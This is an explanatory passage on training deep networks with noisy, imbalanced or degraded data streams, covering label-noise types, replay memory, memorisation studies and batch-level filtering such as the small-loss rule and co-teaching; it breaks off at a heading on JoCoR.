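# Training deep networks on noisy, imbalanced or low-quality data streams: filtering, keeping and replaying examples

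## Noisy, skewed and low-quality data arriving as a stream

A deep network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction, such as "cat". It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training uses examples to adjust them. In the textbook case, the examples form a fixed collection, every example has a correct label, and the classes are about equal in size. Data gathered from websites, hospitals or sensors often meet none of these conditions. A data stream is a sequence of training examples that arrive in order from a source that may change over time, and the network usually sees each example only once.

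Researchers long treated wrong labels and learning from streams as separate problems. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) described *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* as the first work to tackle the two together. Most of the experiments classify images. Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, reviewed 81 methods for learning from streams and found that 61 of the studies used the CIFAR collections of small photographs.

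### Learning from batches

A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the example's label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the labelled class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

The training program takes a small group of examples, a batch, and averages their losses. It computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise that average fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, write the step as

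$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t - \eta \nabla \left( \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,\tilde{y}) \in B_t} \ell(f(x;\Theta_t), \tilde{y}) \right)$$

Here $\Theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $f$ for the network, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The label $\tilde{y}$ given to the input $x$ may differ from the true class $y$. The formula has no term for whether the label is right, so training on a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" moves the network towards predicting "cat".

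The goal is for the network to generalise. Researchers usually train it on flawed data and measure its accuracy on a test set of unseen, correctly labelled examples. Low training loss does not show that a network generalises, because a large network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones.

### Wrong labels

The noise rate is the share of examples whose label is wrong. Song and colleagues cite rates between 8% and 38.5% for real data sets. Data sets with the same rate can contain very different errors, which researchers divide into four kinds.

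Symmetric noise spreads label errors evenly across the wrong classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, an example keeps its true label with probability 0.6 and takes each of the nine others with probability 0.4/9, or about 4.4%, so a frog is mislabelled "truck" as often as "deer". Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, call this pattern unlikely in practice, although it is the main baseline in experiments. They also describe a variant that draws the new label from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels this way makes only 36% of all labels wrong, so "40% noise" can mean different things in different papers.

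Class-to-class noise, which most papers call asymmetric, mislabels examples as a similar class, such as trucks as "automobile" or deer as "horse". The chance of an error depends on the true class but not on the particular picture. The nominal rate can mislead here too, because if only five of ten equally sized classes have a look-alike, flipping 40% of the labels in those five makes only 20% of all labels wrong.

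With input-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the individual image. An annotator is more likely to misread a faint skin lesion than an obvious one, even when both belong to the same class. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, simulate this with a network trained on clean data. They draw each image's flip rate from a bell curve around the target noise rate. To choose the wrong label, they remove the true class from the network's prediction and sample from the other classes in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so a mislabelled image tends to receive the label of a disease it resembles.

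Open-set noise differs from other label noise because the example's true class is missing from the label set. Cordeiro and Carneiro give the example of a CIFAR photograph mixed into the handwritten digits of MNIST and labelled "7". Relabelling cannot fix such an example because none of the ten digits is correct. Automatic web searches produce many such errors.

### Unequal classes and poor inputs

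Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. Classes with few examples are called tail classes, and the imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Imbalance can arise unintentionally when researchers collect images from the web. *WebVision Database* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection of 2.4 million images found by searching Google and Flickr for 1,000 concepts. The number of images per concept ranged from 300 to more than 10,000, an imbalance ratio above 33, and depended on how many search terms the concept had and what the two sites could supply.

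Poor inputs are examples whose content is degraded, whether or not their labels are correct. An out-of-focus photograph of a retina, for example, hardly shows the signs of disease, even though its diagnosis may be correct. Poor inputs and wrong labels often occur together because an annotator who cannot see the object has to guess, and Cordeiro and Carneiro list poor image quality among the sources of label errors. Researchers have still mostly studied the two problems separately. Cordeiro and Carneiro's survey and that of Song and colleagues both cover only faults in the labels.

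### One pass instead of many

Ordinary training goes through a fixed data set many times. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (full passes) in batches of 256, which is about 39,000 gradient steps. A method that needs to track how the loss on an example changes has plenty of time to do so.

Training on a stream doesn't allow that time. Bidaki and colleagues list the usual conditions for online continual learning: data arrive in small batches, the model makes a single pass through them, and successive portions of the stream, called tasks, contain different classes. Some studies don't require the classes to differ.

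Methods described as "one pass" can still store some examples for later use. Kim and colleagues hold the newest few hundred or few thousand examples in a temporary buffer until their filter has checked them. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, take one gradient step on each incoming batch but train for 256 epochs on the small set of examples that they keep. They cannot train again on discarded examples, but they can train on the kept ones for as long as the available computation allows. A comparison of methods is therefore fair only if each is allowed a similar amount of computation.

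### What can shift

A distribution shift is a change in the statistical make-up of the data, and it can take several forms. *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) describes the general case, in which the environment draws an input and its label from a distribution $P_t$ at each time step $t$, and $P_t$ may differ from one step to the next.

The inputs may change while the classes stay the same. Bidaki and colleagues give the example of a network trained on handwritten digits that is later given digits in real-world photographs. WebVision has the same 1,000 classes as a well-known subset of ImageNet, whose images human annotators had filtered, so comparing results on the two gives an idea of how much such a change can reduce accuracy. A network that Li and colleagues trained on WebVision had the right class among its five best guesses for 77.9% of WebVision's validation images,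 but for only 70.4% of ImageNet's. A network trained on ImageNet scored about five points lower on WebVision's images than on ImageNet's.

The proportion of each class in the stream may change over time. In the extreme case, which is also the most common in experiments, old classes stop arriving and new ones replace them. Bang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and instead use "blurry" tasks, in which every class can appear in any task but is frequent in only one.

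The relationship between inputs and labels may change over time, so that the same input needs a different label. For example, users of a mail service may start marking messages as spam that they used to welcome. Labels that were correct when they arrived then become wrong, so any method that stores old examples may train on outdated labels.

The noise rate may change over time, for instance when a company replaces trained annotators with cheaper ones. It can also change when different classes arrive, even if people label the same way as before. When Li and colleagues had 200 WebVision images per class checked, 199 of the images for "tractor" were correct, but only 24 of those for "lighter" were. If a stream delivered the "tractor" class first and then the "lighter" class, its noise rate would rise from below 1% to 88%.

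### Forgetting and the replay memory

Gradient steps on new data change the parameters that encode what the network learned before. The resulting loss of accuracy on earlier data, called forgetting, can be nearly total. Kim and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as five successive pairs, with 20% symmetric noise. Plain training on the stream ended at 18.5% accuracy over all ten classes, while offline training on all the classes together, at the same noise rate, reached 65.6%. Some of the gap arises because the network saw the stream only once. But the last pair makes up 20% of the test images, so a network that recognised only that pair would also score roughly 18.5%.

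The most common remedy is a replay memory, a store of limited size that holds past examples. Replay means training on examples from this store alongside the new data. Of the 81 methods that Bidaki and colleagues reviewed, 62 use some form of replay. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, write the plain version as the minimisation of

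$$L_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the current batch, $z_1$ to $z_m$ are the stored examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old data against the new. Each $z_i$ consists of an input and the label it arrived with. If that label is wrong, replay repeats the error.

The replay memory is usually tiny. Kim and colleagues allow 500 examples for CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set, as do Bang and colleagues. Replay therefore introduces another imbalance, between the many new examples and the few old ones, which *LibContinual* (2025) describes as a critical issue with simple replay. A retention rule determines which examples enter and leave the memory. The standard baseline is reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the memory.

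Two scores sum up how a network fares on a sequence of $T$ tasks. Let $a_{i,j}$ be its test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Final average accuracy and average forgetting are then, in the notation of Bidaki and colleagues,

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j} \qquad F_T = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left( \max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j} \right)$$

Forgetting on a task is the drop from the network's best accuracy on that task to its accuracy at the end of training. Suppose there are three tasks. Accuracy on the first falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy on the second falls from 85% to 65%, and the third ends at 88%. Final average accuracy is 71%, and average forgetting over the first two tasks is 25 points. A network that scored a steady 50% on every task would show no forgetting, so a low forgetting score means little without the accuracy.

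### How researchers build the experiments

In most experiments, researchers start with a clean data set and damage it in a controlled way. For label noise, they flip a set share of the training labels, commonly 20%, 40% or 60%, following one of the patterns above. For open-set noise, de Santana and Cordeiro replaced up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with images from CIFAR-100, a related data set with 100 classes, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. Because researchers keep the true labels, they can compute purity, the share of selected or stored examples whose labels are correct. On a real stream, they would have to check the labels by hand to do this.

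For imbalance, the usual recipe cuts the class sizes exponentially. If the largest class has $n_1$ examples, $C$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio, class $k$ keeps

$$n_k = n_1 \, \rho^{-(k-1)/(C-1)}$$

On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the class sizes are 5,000, 2,997, 1,796 and so on down to 50. Only 12,406 of the 50,000 images remain, so a drop in accuracy reflects the smaller data set as well as the class imbalance.

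When label noise is combined with class imbalance, most of the examples labelled as the smallest class can be wrong. Adding 40% symmetric noise to that imbalanced set leaves about 30 of the 50 tail images with their correct label and gives the same label to some 550 images from other classes. Roughly 95% of the examples with the tail label are then mislabelled, compared with 40% of the whole set.

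Researchers turn the result into a stream by feeding in the classes in sequence. Kim and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five. Both they and Bang and colleagues set one noise rate for a whole run, so these benchmarks do not test a deliberate change in the noise rate over time.

Other data sets contain errors that nobody put there on purpose. The estimates below are those that Song and colleagues collected.

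| Data set | Training images | Classes | Origin of the labels | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | 1 million | 14 | Sellers' text on shopping sites | 38.5% |
| WebVision | 2.4 million | 1,000 | Search terms on Google and Flickr | 20% |
| Food-101N | 310,000 | 101 | Search keywords | 18.4% |
| ANIMAL-10N | 50,000 | 10 | People labelling look-alike animals | 8% |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 | 10 | Paid crowd workers | 9%, 18% or 40.2% |

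These noise rates are less certain than they look. For WebVision, Li and colleagues asked three people per image whether the label was right. For about 20% of the images, none of the three said it was, and later papers repeat this figure. Only 66% of the images got two or three yes votes, so a majority rule would put the noise rate at 34%. The rate for CIFAR-10N is more reliable because its images have known true labels to compare with the crowd workers' answers. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) notes this as an advantage over Clothing1M.

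Researchers also tend to trim the real datasets. Cordeiro and Carneiro note that most papers train on only the first 50 classes of WebVision. Kim and colleagues used WebVision's 14 largest classes, with 47,784 images, and paired them at random into seven tasks. The resulting stream has real label errors, but its order is artificial and it leaves out the tail classes.

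## How wrong labels, rare classes and poor inputs damage a network

Each example in a batch changes the network's parameters through the gradient of its own loss. The size and direction of that gradient determine how much harm a bad example can do and how little influence a rare one has.

### What one label does to the gradient

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

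$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For an example with the label $\tilde{y}$, the cross-entropy loss is therefore

$$\ell = -\log p_{\tilde{y}} = -z_{\tilde{y}} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $z_k$ gives $p_k$. The first term adds $-1$ for the labelled class and nothing for the others, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = \tilde{y} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

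For each example, gradient descent raises the logit of the labelled class in proportion to $1 - p_{\tilde{y}}$ and lowers the logit of every other class $k$ in proportion to $p_k$.

Suppose a network is 90% sure that a photograph shows a dog. If the label is "dog", the example pulls the dog logit up with a strength of only 0.1, because there is little left to correct. If the label is "cat", and the network gave that class a probability of 0.01, the example pulls the cat logit up with a strength of 0.99 and pushes the dog logit down with a strength of 0.9. The wrong label therefore pulls about ten times as hard as the correct one. Large gradients let a network correct its own mistakes, but the formula produces equally large gradients when the annotator made the mistake. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) points out that,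 in the full network, the label affects the gradient only through the difference between prediction and label.

One strong pull in the wrong direction need not change what the network predicts. Imagine many nearly identical dog photographs, a share $\eta$ of which have wrong labels. If the network gives all of them the same probability $p$ of being dogs, the average pull on the dog logit is

$$(1-\eta)(1-p) - \eta p = 1 - \eta - p$$

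which is zero at $p = 1 - \eta$. At a noise rate of 10%, nine correct labels pulling with 0.1 exactly balance one wrong label pushing with 0.9, and the network settles at 90% "dog". It is less confident than it should be, but its best guess is still right. The greater danger comes when the network can tell the photographs apart and fit each one's label separately.

### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

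Large networks can memorise random labels for an entire data set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and kept the training settings unchanged. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the correct labels scored 85.8% on the test set. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and test error rose steadily with their share.

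The experiments ruled out a common explanation among researchers, that networks generalise because their design or training keeps them too simple to memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle for learning theory.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks memorise real data the way they memorise random data. They trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different random initialisations, and counted how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real data, the networks classified some examples correctly almost every time and misclassified others almost every time. With random inputs, the misclassification rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. The easy examples in real data seem to follow patterns that many examples share, which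 a network learns within one epoch.

They then randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unseen images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made networks fit random labels more slowly, with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had found that such techniques do not explain why networks generalise, but this result suggests that they can delay memorisation.

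The gradient helps to explain why a network learns correct labels before it fits wrong ones. Each label pulls on the network with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives that label. At the start of training on ten classes, the network gives each class about 10%, so every label pulls with a strength of about 0.9. In a batch of 100 examples with 40 wrong labels, the wrong ones supply 40% of the total pull. If the errors are random, the wrong labels also pull in different directions, while the correct ones reinforce each other. Once the network is 90% sure of the true class of every example, the 60 correct labels pull with a combined strength of 6 and the 40 wrong ones with almost 40. The wrong labels then supply 87% of the total pull, because the network already fits the correct ones.

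Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Their theorem covers two clusters of points in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Early in training, the gradient points towards the correct boundary between the clusters, and the classifier becomes more accurate even on the mislabelled points. As the correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient, the many remaining dimensions let the classifier fit every wrong label.

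*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when multilayer perceptrons, networks without the special layers used for images, memorise wrong labels. After five epochs, the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training examples at 20% noise and 83% at 80% noise, and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels. The small-loss rule, which treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled, relies on the period before memorisation.

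The timetable suggests that a network is much more likely to memorise wrong labels over hundreds of epochs on a small replay memory than in a single pass through a stream. The exact epochs depend on the network, the data and the learning rate.

Networks also don't always learn correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. They trained on the full data set at every step instead of small batches, and a three-layer network trained the same way on MNIST showed a similar order early in training. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example from the start.

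Memorising wrong labels does not always ruin what a network has learned. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted training sums, although they had never been shown those answers. Later they memorised the wrong answers, yet remained almost perfect on new sums. Arithmetic follows an exact rule, so a model can store exceptions and still apply the rule to other sums. Photographs follow no such rule, and studies usually find that test accuracy on them falls when a network memorises wrong labels.

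### Why rare classes keep a high loss

Class imbalance harms training even when every label is correct. In the version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, a random batch of 256 contains, on average, 103 images from the largest class and one from the smallest. At the start of training, that one image pushes its class's logit up with a strength of 0.9, while the other 255 images push the same logit down with a strength of 0.1 each, or 25.5 in total.

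*Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation* (2020) identifies this mismatch as the main reason for low accuracy on tail classes. *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) adds that the mismatch shrinks the last-layer weights of the tail classes, which keeps their logits low.

The downward push weakens as the predicted probability of the tail class falls. If the network cannot yet tell the classes apart, the upward and downward pushes balance when each class's predicted probability equals its share of the data, which is 0.4% for the smallest class and 40% for the largest. A correctly labelled image then has a loss of 5.5 if it belongs to the smallest class and 0.9 if it belongs to the largest. A tail image would have a lower loss if it were mislabelled as the largest class. Cordeiro and Carneiro warn that hard examples with correct labels can look like mislabelled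 ones, and an example can be hard simply because its class is rare.

Showing the network images from rare classes more often increases their total influence on training. But repetition adds no new images, and *Class-Aware Universum Inspired Re-Balance Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) finds that the direction of their gradient hardly changes, which limits how well the network generalises to other members of those classes.

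The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how well a network learns rare classes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent made less progress on rare classes than on common ones, even for a linear classifier with random inputs. This difference vanished on artificial data whose inputs were almost orthogonal, meaning that they had almost nothing in common, because the classifier could then learn each example independently. Imbalance harms learning when common and rare classes depend on the same parameters, as they do in most image classifiers.

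### When memorising is necessary

If wrong labels do their harm through memorisation, preventing all memorisation looks like an obvious remedy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this has a cost. Feldman measured the memorisation of a training example $i$ as the difference between two probabilities:

$$m_i = q_i^{\text{with}} - q_i^{\text{without}}$$

An example's memorisation value is the chance that a network trained on the whole data set gives the example its label, minus the chance that a network trained on everything except that example does so. If networks give a photograph its label 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation value is 0.75.

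A class contains many subpopulations. "Bird", for example, covers different species, seen from different angles, in the sky or among leaves. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so many appear only once in a data set of $n$ examples. Some of these single examples are oddities that will almost never recur. Others represent subpopulations that make up about one in $n$ of all images, and memorising such an example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation.

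The algorithm cannot tell from one example which sort it has, so it must fit both sorts or lose accuracy on the useful ones. Each rare kind adds very little to the test error, but together they add a lot. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible.

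A network has to memorise some wrong labels for the same reason. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the only evidence available, so the network does best to follow it as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. If a mislabelled example is of a common kind, the network can infer the true label from similar examples, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

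Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a data set. For every training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The memorised images included both atypical and mislabelled examples.

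"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" found 1,015 pairs of CIFAR-100 images in which memorising the training image substantially improved accuracy on the test image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

This is good evidence that memorisation can help, though part of the benefit comes from flaws in the data sets. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these showed similar but separate scenes. On MNIST, where the images vary less and each class has thousands of examples, there were only 35 pairs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular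 Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical data sets, and that memorising errors may hurt when the noise rate is high.

Feldman also cites results from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the network and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. Accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without it. On MNIST the gap was about one point. Private training may also lower accuracy in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not explain all of either gap.

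Feldman's theory justifies fitting a rare example only when its given label is the most likely one, so it does not justify fitting every rare example in a noisy stream. In the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set with 40% symmetric noise, about 95% of the images with the smallest class's label belong to other classes. Memorising those wrong labels probably does more harm than good, but losing the 30 or so correctly labelled images of that class would harm the network most. A filter would have to separate the two groups even though both have high losses.

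### Poor inputs do a different kind of damage

*Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) compared four ways of corrupting 40% of CIFAR-10: assigning random labels, replacing images with random noise, shuffling the pixels of each image differently, and shuffling those of every affected image in the same way. In every case the network eventually fitted the corrupted training set almost perfectly.

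With random labels, accuracy on clean images rose and then fell, so stopping early helped. With the three kinds of corrupted images, stopping early could substantially reduce accuracy on clean images. This is probably because a meaningless image has little in common with a real one. A network can memorise its label without much changing its response to real photographs, while it continues to learn from the intact examples. Learning to label a real dog "cat", by contrast, changes the features that the network uses for other dogs. These experiments destroyed the images completely, so they are weaker evidence about mild blur or poor lighting, which leave an image similar to the good ones.

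In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned five language models, which means they took models already trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on a specific task. Across four tasks, wrong labels generally did the most harm, while grammatical and typing errors in the inputs occasionally improved results slightly.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), the preprint of the study, reports scores for three models on three tasks. For label noise, the researchers swapped "positive" and "negative" in reviews, or replaced the correct answer to a question with an answer from another example. Typing noise changed single characters in about 10% of the input words, and grammatical noise altered verbs and articles in about 15%. The table shows scores on clean test data after training at the highest noise level, 40%. Sentiment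 is scored by accuracy, and question answering by overlap with the correct answer.

| Task and model | Clean training | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
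| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Wrong labels did much more harm than the other errors, but the errors were not equally severe. A flipped label trains the network to give the opposite answer, while a review with a typing error in every tenth word is still easy to understand. The study therefore shows that common input errors do little harm, but not what happens when an input becomes unreadable.

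Small differences in the table mean little. Llama-2 scored higher on sentiment with 30% of the labels flipped (95.1) than with none, and its question-answering score was 52.2 at 30% noise but 73.9 at 40%. The preprint reports extra runs with different random seeds for only one of these conditions, Llama-2 on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped.

Sentiment labels are also an especially hard case because there are only two classes, so every error assigns the same wrong label. At 40% noise, 60% of the examples in a class have the correct label and 40% have the wrong one. With ten classes and symmetric noise at the same rate, each wrong label appears on only about 4% of the examples.

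### How much random noise a network can withstand

That lead can be very small if there is enough data. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for every correct one, a network with four convolutional layers still reached 91% test accuracy. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. By the balance calculation above, a network trained on such data should give the true class a probability of about 10.9% and every other class 9.9%, just enough to pick the right class. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

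Most of the noisy images were copies of the clean ones, so the same digit image appeared many times with different labels. That could have made memorisation harder, because no single label fits all the copies. In a check on a smaller set, the noisy examples came from other images, and the results were almost identical.

This robustness depends on several conditions, above all the number of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each was accompanied by ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. Most other studies corrupt existing labels, which reduces the number of correct ones. Huang and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and obtained 61% accuracy, even with early stopping. Their training set had a smaller share of wrong labels than the CIFAR-10 set of Rolnick and colleagues, but only about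 a fifth as many labels that were certain to be correct. The two studies used different networks, so the lack of correct labels may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. The same procedure gave 17% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class.

The correct label also has to remain the most common one for each kind of image. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by concentrating errors on particular classes. Accuracy held up until the most frequent wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. Symmetric noise easily meets this condition, but class-to-class noise may not.

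The effects of random label errors cancel out better in a large batch, and accuracy under noise improved as the researchers raised the batch size from 32 to 256. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each noise level, and noisier data needed lower rates. Even then, noisy labels always gave worse results than the same number of clean labels.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy under symmetric noise as long as the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. The proof applies as the amount of data grows without bound, so it doesn't establish how well a network will do on a tail class with 50 images that arrive once, in small batches.

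## Filtering examples inside each batch

A wrong label can harm a network only if it contributes to an update. Batch-level filtering tries to prevent this by choosing which examples to learn from within each batch. It compares only the examples in that batch, so it needs no record of the rest of the stream. Most methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Load a batch and give each example a score, often its loss.
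2. Rank the examples by score.
3. Keep a fixed share of them (the selection ratio) or all those that pass a threshold.
4. Average the gradients of the kept examples and update the network.

Computing an example's loss takes less computation than training on it. The loss requires only a forward pass, which also computes the prediction, while training adds a backward pass to compute the gradient. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, put the forward pass at a third of the total computation or less.

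### A batch of eight photographs

The invented batch below shows how the rules differ. A network is trained to tell cats from dogs, and two of the eight labels are wrong (a noise rate of 25%). The last column gives the losses of a second network with different parameters.

| Photograph | Given label | Probability of that label | Loss | Second network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat | 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
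| Ordinary cat | cat | 60% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Hairless cat | cat | 15% | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| Mislabelled dog | cat | 2% | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Clear dog | dog | 90% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary dog | dog | 55% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Dimly lit dog | dog | 30% | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Mislabelled cat | dog | 40% | 0.92 | 3.00 |

In the first network, the mislabelled dog has the highest loss, but the mislabelled cat has a lower loss than two correctly labelled photographs. So no cut-off on that network's loss can separate the right labels from the wrong ones.

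### The small-loss rule

The small-loss rule trains only on the examples with the lowest losses. If it drops a quarter of this batch, it removes the mislabelled dog and the hairless cat. The share of correctly labelled examples rises from 75% to 83%, but the network loses its only example of an unusual cat.

The rule has to act before the network memorises wrong labels, but at the very start of training the losses are no guide to the labels because the network has learned nothing yet. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, therefore raised the share of dropped examples gradually. In epoch $T$, their method keeps the share

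$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the final share to drop and $T_k$ is the epoch in which the schedule reaches it. They set $\tau$ to the true noise rate and $T_k$ to 10. With $\tau$ at 25%, the method would keep seven of the eight photographs in epoch 5 and six from epoch 10 onwards.

This schedule can't be applied unchanged to a stream. With batches of 128, ten epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 3,900 steps, while a single pass ends after 391. The schedule would have to count steps instead of epochs, and the losses would have far less time to become informative. A fixed $\tau$ also assumes that every batch has about the same noise rate.

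The best value of $\tau$ isn't necessarily the noise rate. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Han and colleagues' method reached 75.9% accuracy when it dropped 25% of each batch, 91.3% when it dropped 50%, 98.6% when it dropped 62.5% and 79.4% when it dropped 75%. The ranking is imperfect, so dropping more than half probably removes more of the remaining wrong labels. Han and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at 75% to a lack of training data.

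### Co-teaching: two networks choose for each other

A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. If a mislabelled example has a low loss, the network trains on it and lowers the loss further. Co-teaching uses two networks with different starting parameters to avoid this. Each network picks its low-loss examples from the batch, and the other network trains on them.

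In the invented batch, the second network has high losses on both mislabelled photographs, so the six examples it selects for the first network are all correctly labelled. The first network's selection still includes the mislabelled cat, so the exchange keeps the first network from reinforcing its own error, but the second network trains on it. Han and colleagues expect the receiving network to weaken such errors, because the two networks learn differently and tend to make different mistakes.

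The comparison included a version of MentorNet, an earlier method, that applies the small-loss rule with only one network, so we can estimate how much the second network adds. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | Plain training | Small-loss rule, one network | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45% class-to-class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

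With symmetric noise, most of the gain comes from the small-loss rule, and the second network adds two or three points. The second network adds over 14 points with class-to-class noise, where all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, so the errors are easier to mistake for a real pattern.

The comparison with plain training somewhat favors the filters. The figures are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs, long after the plain network's accuracy had peaked, so stopping its training early would have narrowed the gap.

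### JoCoR: selecting by agreement

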